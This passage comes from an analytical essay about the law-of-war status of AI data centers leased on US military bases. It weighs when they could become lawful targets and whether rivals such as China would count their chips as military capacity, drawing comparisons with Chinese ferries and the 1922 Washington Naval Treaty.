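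No public evidence shows that any military used the data centers, or that a government contract covered them. Amazon has a large Pentagon cloud contract, which it shares with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But the Pentagon generally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises unless an official approves an exception, and Klonowska and Schmitt knew of no such approval. In their view, a data center is a lawful target only if the building itself serves the military, whatever contracts the company holds.

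Lawyers agree on much of this but differ in how firmly they judge the strikes. Just Security's analysis concludes that the strikes were illegal if the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to have one later, but that the public facts do not settle the matter. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call the strikes likely war crimes. The digital rights group SMEX argues that data centers should not be considered lawful targets, but also wants governments and companies to take precautions so that the centers do not become lawful targets. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a center supporting the Pentagon's cloud contract is a lawful target, but he was describing centers that serve the military solely or primarily. Nobody has shown that the ones in the Gulf did.

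Other states besides Iran have attacked data centers. Moffet and Travers report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on March 5. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) discusses attacks on data centers by Russia and Ukraine and the legal justifications they offered. A developer therefore cannot assume that an enemy will wait for good evidence before attacking, even though the law requires it to.

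### Five versions of the example campus

The table applies the test to the example campus during a war. It assumes that the tenant does no military work except under the claim in the first column.

| Government claim | What qualifies as a military objective | Where lawyers would disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General seizure laws only, no government use | Nothing | Whether an enemy may rely on the American "war-sustaining" view |
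| A lease that the Army can revoke at will | Nothing | Very little, unless the Army has plans for the site |
| 1% of the chips as rent | The building that holds the Army's chips, if they do military work | Whether the whole building qualifies or only the Army's room |
| A standby contract that the government has not activated | Probably nothing at first, then the building with the committed chips once activation is nearly certain | How much a conditional promise proves |
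| An activated standby contract | Every building where the Army's work runs | Whether whole buildings qualify or only parts of them |

A seizure law that covers a data center is not enough to show purpose, because such laws cover so much of American industry that most of the country's factories would then be targets from the first day of a war. Being on an Army base does not change this much. Moffet and Travers suggest that a data center could qualify by location if it stands inside a secure military area, but their example is a center placed close to the forces whose data it processes. The example campus is on the base because the Army had land to lease. It is still in more danger there than elsewhere, because an enemy may lawfully attack the base's headquarters or ammunition stores even if the attack also damages the data center, provided that the civilian harm it expects is not excessive.

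The Army's right to revoke the lease is poor evidence of future military computing, because the tenant would take its chips away if the lease ended. But if the Army gave notice in order to install an air defense battery, the battery's site could qualify as a military objective by purpose, meaning its intended future use, before the first launcher arrived.

If the government takes one percent of the campus's computing as rent, it gets 1,500 chips, or about 21 racks. The other 99% serves civilians, but that doesn't affect whether the building is a military objective, because the test is only whether the building contributes effectively to military action. That contribution could be substantial. At 1,000 tokens a second each, 1,500 chips could have handled six times the Maven targeting system's load on its busiest day of the Iran war.

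Whether the data center is a lawful target depends on what the Army runs there. Using it to control drone swarms would clearly make it one. A database of soldiers' pay, which the commander at Fort Bliss suggested, is a harder case. Klonowska and Schmitt say that personnel records of civilian employees with no part in military capability would not make it a target, and soldiers' pay records fall somewhere between those records and drone control.

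The Army might keep copies of its data and models at other sites. Just Security's analysis concludes that this would reduce but not eliminate the advantage of destroying one site. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), holds that an attacker should assess the advantage regardless of backups elsewhere.

Most lawyers would then treat the whole building as the target, because they define an object by its physical structure. Schmitt and a minority of others think the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can identify and hit the military part alone. Both sides agree that a separate building with no military work remains civilian. If the campus has five data halls in five buildings and the Army's chips are all in one, the other four are not targets, even though they share an owner and address.

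The most disputed kind of claim is a standby contract that the government has not yet activated. Suppose the tenant has promised the government 15,000 chips within 72 hours of a call. Moffet and Travers list an explicit contract to host future military AI as one way a data center could qualify by purpose. Such a contract is much better evidence than a seizure law because it records what both the government and the tenant intend, perhaps down to the number of chips.

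The tenant has promised to supply the chips only if the government asks, which it may never do. If a conditional promise were enough to make a data center a lawful target, an enemy could also shoot down any airliner pledged to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet while it carried tourists. If the contract covers all the tenant's data centers and lets the tenant choose which chips to supply, an enemy cannot know that the Army will use this campus. The enemy has a much stronger case if the contract names a hall that the developer has already fitted out for secret work and connected to the base.

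In the first hours of a limited conflict, the campus is probably still civilian. But if, later in the war, the Army is short of chips, has activated similar contracts elsewhere and has told the tenant to clear the hall, a reasonable commander could conclude that military use is coming. The government might therefore expose the campus to lawful attack days before getting any computing power from it.

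**An activated contract.** Once the Army's work is running, the building qualifies as a military objective by use, whether the Army obtained the chips by contract, priority order, or seizure. Identifying the right building is difficult. In *Vilken server får jag bekämpa?* (2026), Sävland, a Swedish army captain, imagines a brigade that has traced an enemy's military computing service to a commercial cloud, where computations can move between physical servers. Sävland asks whether the brigade has found one server, several, or a whole data center. On the example campus, every hall would become a military objective if software spread the Army's jobs across all 150,000 chips. Keeping those jobs on fixed racks in one building would limit the target to that building.

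A data center stops being a military objective and becomes civilian again when the Army's computing jobs end, unless the enemy has good reason to expect more of them. An enemy working from old intelligence could easily miss the change.

### Exposure that does not depend on a claim on the chips

The campus's gas plant is a separate structure, so it needs its own assessment. If the example lease required the developer to support the base during long grid outages, as the Army's June power-plant offer does, the plant would become a military objective once it supplied the base's military operations, even if most of its power still went to the tenant's chips. It might qualify earlier, based on its purpose, because an enemy that planned to cut the public grid could be nearly sure the base would then draw on the plant. Destroying the plant would stop the whole data center, so the base's claim on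 electricity could put the chips at more risk than a right to revoke the lease would.

The tenant's ordinary business can also make the data center a target, whether it is on federal or private land. If the tenant sells the Pentagon access to its model and processes the Pentagon's requests on the campus, the chips are already in military use. Kalpouzos told The Intercept that a facility could also become targetable if it is currently training a language model used in military operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects. Having trained the model in the past is not enough.

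The government's own statements can help an enemy argue that a data center is a lawful target. An enemy's lawyers could quote what the Pentagon told a court about its reliance on xAI's data centers around Memphis as evidence that the sites contribute to military action. That statement would help them more than a general seizure law would, but they would still have to show what a particular building was doing at the time of the attack.

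### When civilians share the building

Even if the data center is a military objective, an enemy may not attack it if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The enemy must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Suppose the Army is using 50,000 of the tenant's chips in a building that also holds the tenant's other 100,000. Lawyers disagree about whether the enemy must count the loss of those other 100,000 chips as civilian harm. They would cost $3 billion to replace at $30,000 each.

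According to Just Security's analysis, the United States and Israel treat a building that cannot be attacked in parts as a single military objective, so destroying the civilian equipment inside does not count as civilian damage. The ICRC holds the other main view, that servers do count if the attacker can identify them as purely civilian. The American position gives American data centers less protection, since an enemy that adopted it could ignore the $3 billion. Moffet and Travers are stricter than the ICRC and argue that bombing a mixed data center may be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers unless they are housed separately.

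Both main views require the enemy to count harm to people, including any of the campus's 100 or so employees who are in the building. The employees are civilians, although UNIDIR notes that data center staff could lose their protection while directly participating in hostilities. Maintaining the cooling probably would not count as participation, but adjusting a targeting model for a battle in progress might.

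The enemy must also consider foreseeable harm outside the building if it involves death, injury or physical damage. Harm to patients would count if a hospital could not treat them without the tenant's model. Customers losing access to their bank balances would not count unless it eventually led to physical harm, for example by leaving them without food. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of function without physical harm counts, or whether civilian data is a protected object. The enemy may also not know which customers a data center serves, since companies rarely disclose this.

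The enemy's precautions could include choosing a different method of attack. If a cyberattack could cut off the Army's computing jobs with the same military effect and less harm to civilians, the enemy should use it instead of a missile. An enemy that had to use a missile might choose an hour when few employees were at work.

The defending government must also take feasible steps to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt argue in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers may determine the risk to civilians. ICRC's *Before the fighting begins* (2026) likewise calls for planning military objectives with civilian protection in mind. South Korea keeps sensitive defense documents in a dedicated military data center. When North Korea attacked that center in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected.

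A base lease is a good place to require similar separation. The rules for secret computing might allow the Army to work in a locked hall inside the tenant's building, but most lawyers would still treat the whole building as the target. A separate building for the Army would protect the tenant's halls better, and the example campus has about 850 acres to spare. That building would have to be far enough away that a strike on it would not destroy the others. It would also need its own power supply, since an enemy could otherwise attack the shared gas plant. The developer would want lower rent to cover the extra cost, and the Army could no longer expand quickly into the tenant's halls without making them targets as well.

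## Whether a rival would count it as military capacity

The example campus could be civilian under the law of war and still appear in a rival's estimate of American military strength. A data center's legal status depends on what it is doing or will soon do, but military planners also estimate what an opponent could add to its forces during a war, including private ships, factories and perhaps chips. If Chinese planners counted the campus, they might build more computing capacity to match it, or prepare in peacetime to disable it.

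China's government and armed forces do not appear to have commented publicly on the base leases, and it is unclear whether Russia's have. Any answer is therefore an inference. The best evidence is how the United States treats private Chinese ships and companies that the Chinese state could call up.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for counting the campus has four premises:

1. Outsiders can see that the government has a claim on the compute.
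2. Planners give more weight to what an opponent could do than to what it says it will do.
3. The government could convert the compute to military use soon enough to affect a war.
4. The compute is large compared with what the military already has.

A rival can learn that the government has a claim on the compute, but not how large the claim is. The Army announces its offers publicly and has said that it will take some rent in computing. A rival would also want to know how many chips the Army gets, when it can ask for more and whether the tenant has agreed. Even Congress lacks detailed information about the contracts, according to *Гонка с Китаем или огонь по своим?* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site SecurityLab. Satellite images will show the buildings and the gas plant, but not whose work is running inside. This uncertainty may not help the United States much, because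 a cautious planner can make a pessimistic guess about the claim's size.

Planners have good reason to accept the second premise, because a government can change its intentions in a week, while ships and data centers take years to build. But the premise doesn't limit which private assets count. An army could put soldiers on any city bus, yet no rival counts buses as military capacity. Planners need a way to pick out the private assets that matter, and they often use evidence of intent, such as a military drill.

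Whether the compute could be ready in time depends on the length of the war. Companies cannot quickly upgrade commercial data centers for classified work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), and an unprepared campus would probably need months. A planner worried about a three-week war could safely ignore the campus. In a year-long war, the government would have time to convert it, and unclassified work could start within days. The government would also have a motive to use it. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress in May that the war with Iran had increased the department's daily AI data consumption eightfold.

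The fourth premise depends on whose chips the rival counts, because the compute is large only if the rival assumes that the government could get the tenant's chips as well as those the Army might receive as rent. At $30,000 each, the example campus's 150,000 chips would cost $4.5 billion, half of the $9 billion that the White House approved for the spy agencies' chips and the infrastructure to run them. That is also about 15% of the $29.5 billion request for the Pentagon's own AI data centers, which DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes as a move away from scattered clusters of chips. A 3-gigawatt Fort Bliss could hold about $45 billion worth of chips, more than the whole Pentagon request. But the roughly 1,140 chips that the Army might receive as rent on the example campus would cost only $34 million.

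### How the United States counts Chinese ferries

China may not have enough naval landing ships to invade Taiwan, and civilian ferries could fill part of the gap. Roll-on/roll-off ferries, which vehicles board and leave through large doors, are the most useful because they can carry tanks as well as cars.

Chinese law gives the state a broad claim on such ships. Thorne (2024) told a US congressional commission in *China's National Defense Mobilization System* that the country's mobilization system lets the authorities requisition private property in a crisis. A defense transportation law, in force since 2017, specifically covers civilian transport. Technical standards from 2015 set out how to make several types of new merchant ship, including roll-on/roll-off ferries and container ships, suitable for military use.

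On paper, the Chinese state could therefore call on thousands of ships, but American intelligence has concentrated on far fewer. The United States and its closest allies tracked about 30 commercial ferries modified for military use, according to a classified report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency described in SOFX's *US Intelligence Warns China’s Commercial Ferries Could Bolster Taiwan Invasion Plans* (2025). ABC, the broadcaster that obtained the report, writes in *Classified US intelligence warns of China's preparations for Taiwan invasion* that China is building more than 70 of these large vessels, due by the end of 2026, to carry tanks in amphibious operations.

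Army Recognition reports that the modifications include strengthened bow doors and ballast systems for shallow water, and describes the resulting capacity as far beyond that of the Chinese navy's own landing ships. A ferry on an ordinary route probably has little use for shallow-water ballast, so a ship that has it stands out from the rest of the merchant fleet.

Military exercises have made analysts take the ferries more seriously. Roll-on/roll-off ferries have joined Chinese exercises since at least 2019, according to a US military report cited in a Reuters investigation that Station HYPO reposted. In August 2025, Reuters tracked six ferries and six deck cargo ships to a beach in Guangdong province, where satellites photographed some of them practicing landings (Taipei Times, 2025). Yuster Yu, a retired Taiwanese naval officer, told Reuters that such drills worried him more than China's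 aircraft carriers because the drills showed that China was serious about landing troops. The Pentagon's annual China report, dated December 23, 2025 (Erickson, 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*), also covers the training with civilian ferries, according to Task & Purpose.

An exercise can also lead analysts to worry about more ships. In November 2026, eight civilian vessels, half of them barges, formed a floating bridge about 800 meters long in Dacheng Bay, opposite Taiwan. The Straits Times' *Chinese military tests new Taiwan landing tactics in coastal drills* (2026) reports that satellite analysts saw no purpose-built bridging equipment. If ordinary barges are enough, analysts can no longer identify the militarily useful ones by looking for modifications.

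But analysts do not treat every ferry or barge as a landing ship. In 2022 China's merchant fleet probably could not have supported a major landing in difficult conditions, though it had become much better at carrying troops into undefended ports. A senior security official told Reuters that barges like those in Dacheng Bay would be "live targets" in wartime. In *China's floating-bridge drills don't test a full Taiwan assault*, Honrada (2026) thinks the drills point to seizing small islands, which would need far fewer troops and vehicles.

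In the public accounts, the law made the whole merchant fleet available. Analysts used physical changes to identify the ferries worth tracking, and exercises led them to revise their view of what those ferries could do. Contracts are rarely mentioned, perhaps because the Chinese state can direct shipping companies without them. The intelligence agency's reasoning is classified, so it may have weighed these signals differently.

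### Technology companies and military-civil fusion

The United States applies a looser test to Chinese technology companies. China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to develop civilian and military technology together. Since 2021, a US law known as Section 1260H has required the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. A company can qualify by contributing to China's defense industry through military-civil fusion, which includes being located in a zone set up for the policy. The Pentagon added Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, in January 2025, and Tencent called the listing a mistake.

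A Chinese copy of this rule could cover the example campus by its address alone. However, the Pentagon's list is weak evidence of how planners estimate forces for a war. It mainly restricts whom the Pentagon buys from and damages the listed companies' reputations, so the Pentagon loses little by listing too many. An intelligence agency that counted too many ferries, by contrast, could lead Taiwan to spend scarce money on the wrong defenses.

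In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman makes a similar judgment about AI models based on China's mobilization law. China's legislature proposed the first revisions to the law since 2010 in April 2026. According to Hoffman, the draft would extend stockpiling and priority supply duties to data and software. Hoffman concludes that the legal system treats models like Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as assets the state can mobilize. This conclusion does not rely on any military contract or exercise involving Kimi. By the same standard, most American AI models would also count as mobilizable under the Defense Production Act.

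Hoffman could reply that the Chinese duty is continuous, because companies must prepare for mobilization in peacetime, whereas an American company generally has to act only when ordered to. A base lease with a standby clause would narrow that difference.

Analysts may also rely more on law when they assess AI because they can see less. A satellite can photograph a new bow door on a ferry, but not a change in who is using a rack of chips. A rival assessing the example campus would have the same problem, so it might give more weight to laws and official statements than American analysts did with the ferries.

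### Guns on merchant ships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It also limited how far they could prepare private property for war, because they worried that a navy could arm fast passenger liners and send them to raid enemy shipping.

Article XIV of the treaty banned peacetime preparations in merchant ships for installing weapons to convert them into warships, except that a country could stiffen a ship's decks to carry guns of up to six inches in caliber. The article did not limit a government's legal right to requisition merchant ships in a war.

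The exception was a large concession, since it covered work that is much easier to do while a ship is being built. When war began in 1939, Britain requisitioned dozens of liners and armed them with six-inch guns.

A data hall built to the standards for secret work is the closest equivalent to a stiffened deck. It is expensive to add later, and having it in place shortens the site's conversion from months to days. Under a rule like article XIV, the secure hall would count as military preparation, but the chips and the government's power to seize them would not. The comparison is imperfect because a liner's owner has no commercial reason to mount a gun, while a private company may want a locked, isolated hall for a bank or a hospital.

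### What the base leases signal

| Signal | Chinese ferries | Army leases | Air Force leases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | The state can requisition private ships in a crisis | The same federal laws that apply to private land | The same |
| Contract | Little public evidence | Some rent in computing, but no data center lease announced as signed | No claim on computing; first refusal on power in an outage |
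| Physical preparation | Bow doors and shallow-water ballast | A stated preference for isolated campuses built for Top Secret work; 14 days of backup power | A separate fence and entrance where possible |
| Exercises | Since at least 2019 | None, because no data center is running yet | None, for the same reason |

The two services describe their projects very differently. The U.S. Army linked its share of the computing to weapons systems and said the centers would enhance computing "for the warfighter". Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called AI "a strategic asset for the Army". Bisnow reported that he also spoke of "massive demands" and promised many more such projects.

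The Air Force has consistently said that the centers are for commercial customers, though it may buy services from them. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF exploring lease opportunities for data centers in Alaska* also refers to "commercial-use" construction there.

A Chinese planner has reason to discount both sets of statements, because each service is mainly addressing Americans. The Army wants to show Congress and taxpayers that it gets something for its land, while the Air Force's questions and answers are largely about neighbors' water, power and electricity bills. Without the statements, the planner would see two similar buildings leased under the same statute.

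The fence's location is better evidence than the Air Force's statements, because moving a fence costs money and is visible by satellite. A data center outside the base's security is a poor place for secret work, although the Air Force may simply want to avoid checking the developer's staff at the gate. The Army's November offer suggests the opposite. If a developer builds an isolated campus for Top Secret work, a rival should count it as military capacity from the start, almost regardless of the lease terms.

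The backup power is harder to interpret. If the 14-day requirement is a duty to the base, it ties the site physically to a military user. But commercial data centers also want reliable power, so a rival could not infer much from large generators alone.

### The same chips on private land

A broader objection to the whole argument is that if the government can direct or seize compute anywhere in the country, placing a data center on a base adds little to the total it can claim. *Data Center Warfare*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, projects that global data center power use will grow by 100 GW by 2030, effectively doubling, so today's total is about 100 GW. The 300 MW example campus would add about 0.3% to that. The paper also lists campuses of 11 GW in Texas and 7.2 GW in Montana, both much larger than the campus planned for Fort Bliss.

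Military ties do not depend on a data center's location either. The eight companies in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which together own a large share of the world's data centers. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) argues that the boundary between civilian compute and military command has effectively vanished, because Pentagon networks use the same commercial power and servers as industry. The US government made a similar point in court when it defended xAI's data centers, which are not on a base.

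Putting a data center on a military base does little to bring it within a rival's reach. Erickson notes that China's DF-27 missile, which has a maximum range of 8,000 km, can hit targets in Alaska and part of the continental United States. A private data center in Anchorage would be as exposed as one on the neighboring base.

The ferries partly answer this objection. Chinese law covers the whole merchant fleet, yet American intelligence tracked the modified ferries separately, because a general power does not show where a government has prepared to use it. A base lease could stand out from the rest of American compute in the same way, but only if it comes with a secure hall, a standby contract or an exercise. The example campus has none of these, so a careful rival would probably count any chips the Army receives in rent as military capacity and treat the tenant's chips like any others in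 the country.

A less careful rival might count all 150,000. "Army base" is a simple label, and an analyst may suffer more for wrongly leaving the campus out than for counting too much. The Pentagon's list of Chinese companies suggests that a government can settle for simple labels when mistakes do it little harm.

An exercise would probably change the estimate most. Suppose the Army spent a weekend running its own model on 15,000 of the tenant's ordinary chips to test a standby contract. As with the barges in Dacheng Bay, the exercise would show that the chips could do military work without special equipment. A rival could then reasonably count similar chips in the tenant's other data centers as military capacity, including those on private land.

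### What Chinese and Russian sources say

Foreign coverage of the leases comes from journalists and mostly repeats American reporting. In *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing"), an article for a Chinese financial news site, 李 says that the Army wants campuses combining commercial computing, sensitive military data and on-site power. 李's main concern is whether the sites will have enough electricity and water. Antipov tells Russian readers that the Pentagon expects to use the computing to control drone swarms, then discusses the dispute in Congress over who will pay. Neither writer estimates how much the leases would add to American military strength.

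Chinese commentary on other data centers is more revealing, though it is not official. In August 2026, a blogger argued that American military contracts had turned commercial data centers into lawful targets. The post, 中华网's *专家：数据中心正在成为导弹的靶子 数字心脏暴露风险* (2026), was about Amazon's centers in the Gulf and also claimed, without giving evidence, that Iran's strikes had cut American intelligence analysis by 90%.

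A month later, the same news portal took a much stricter view of what counts as military when the data centers were Chinese. Jacob Stokes of the American think tank CNAS had listed possible ways to stop China from being first to build artificial general intelligence, including military strikes on the data centers that train and run it. 中华网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) objected that these were civilian infrastructure. It also quoted the American critic William Hartung, who called it extremely reckless to attack data centers over how China might use them in future.

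Some commentators in both countries judge the other side's data centers by their potential uses, but their own only by current use. Chinese military writing suggests that China's planners might also judge American data centers by their potential uses. Hoffman quotes a March 2026 analysis in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, which says that civilian technology and infrastructure can be integrated directly into the combat system. The passage is about civilian capacity in general and does not mention American bases. But an officer who plans to use Chinese companies this way would find it natural to expect the United States to use American companies the same way.

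American predictions about Chinese behavior are weaker evidence. An American speaker quoted by ExecutiveGov said of the Chinese and such computing, "if they can't steal it, they will destroy it." The speaker may be right but is guessing.

### Making the status clearer

The government could make it easier for a rival to distinguish the Army's compute from the tenant's. The cheapest step, which would cost almost nothing, is to publish the lease clauses on computing rent, emergency use and revocation. If the clauses gave the Army 1,140 chips and nothing more, a rival would have less reason to assume that the Army had a claim on all 150,000. But an enemy would also learn how much computing the Army had at the site, and the next developer would see exactly what the last one had conceded. If the clauses turned out to be broad, publishing them would give a rival more reason to count the tenant's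 chips as military capacity.

A separate government building would be more convincing because outsiders could see it. At the price of the Texas lease, space and power would cost about $4 million a year for 1,140 chips, or about $50 million a year for a building with room for 15,000. A separate power supply and hardened walls would add to both figures. A rival would certainly count this building as military capacity, but the tenant's halls would look more like any other commercial data center, provided the Army stayed out of them.

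The government could also declare limits, for instance by promising to use no more than 15,000 chips on the campus. If it kept its promise, it would give up the other 135,000, or about $583 million worth of computing over 90 days at $2 per chip-hour. A rival would probably doubt the promise, because the Army cannot sign away the President's powers under the Defense Production Act or the seizure laws, and a government at war has strong reasons to use every power it has.

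A rival might find a limit on preparation easier to believe than a limit on use. A modern article XIV could ban secure halls and connections to secret military networks in commercial buildings. Inspectors could check for both more easily than they could check what software was running, though an AI company would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors near its models. But without a prepared hall, the government might again need months to start secret work.

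The government might not want this clarity. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is public, and part of its value is that a rival knows the United States can move more troops than its military aircraft could carry. The Army could similarly hope that China would count the campus and be more cautious about starting a war. The tenant might disagree, since its chips would be at risk and it has signed nothing with the Army.
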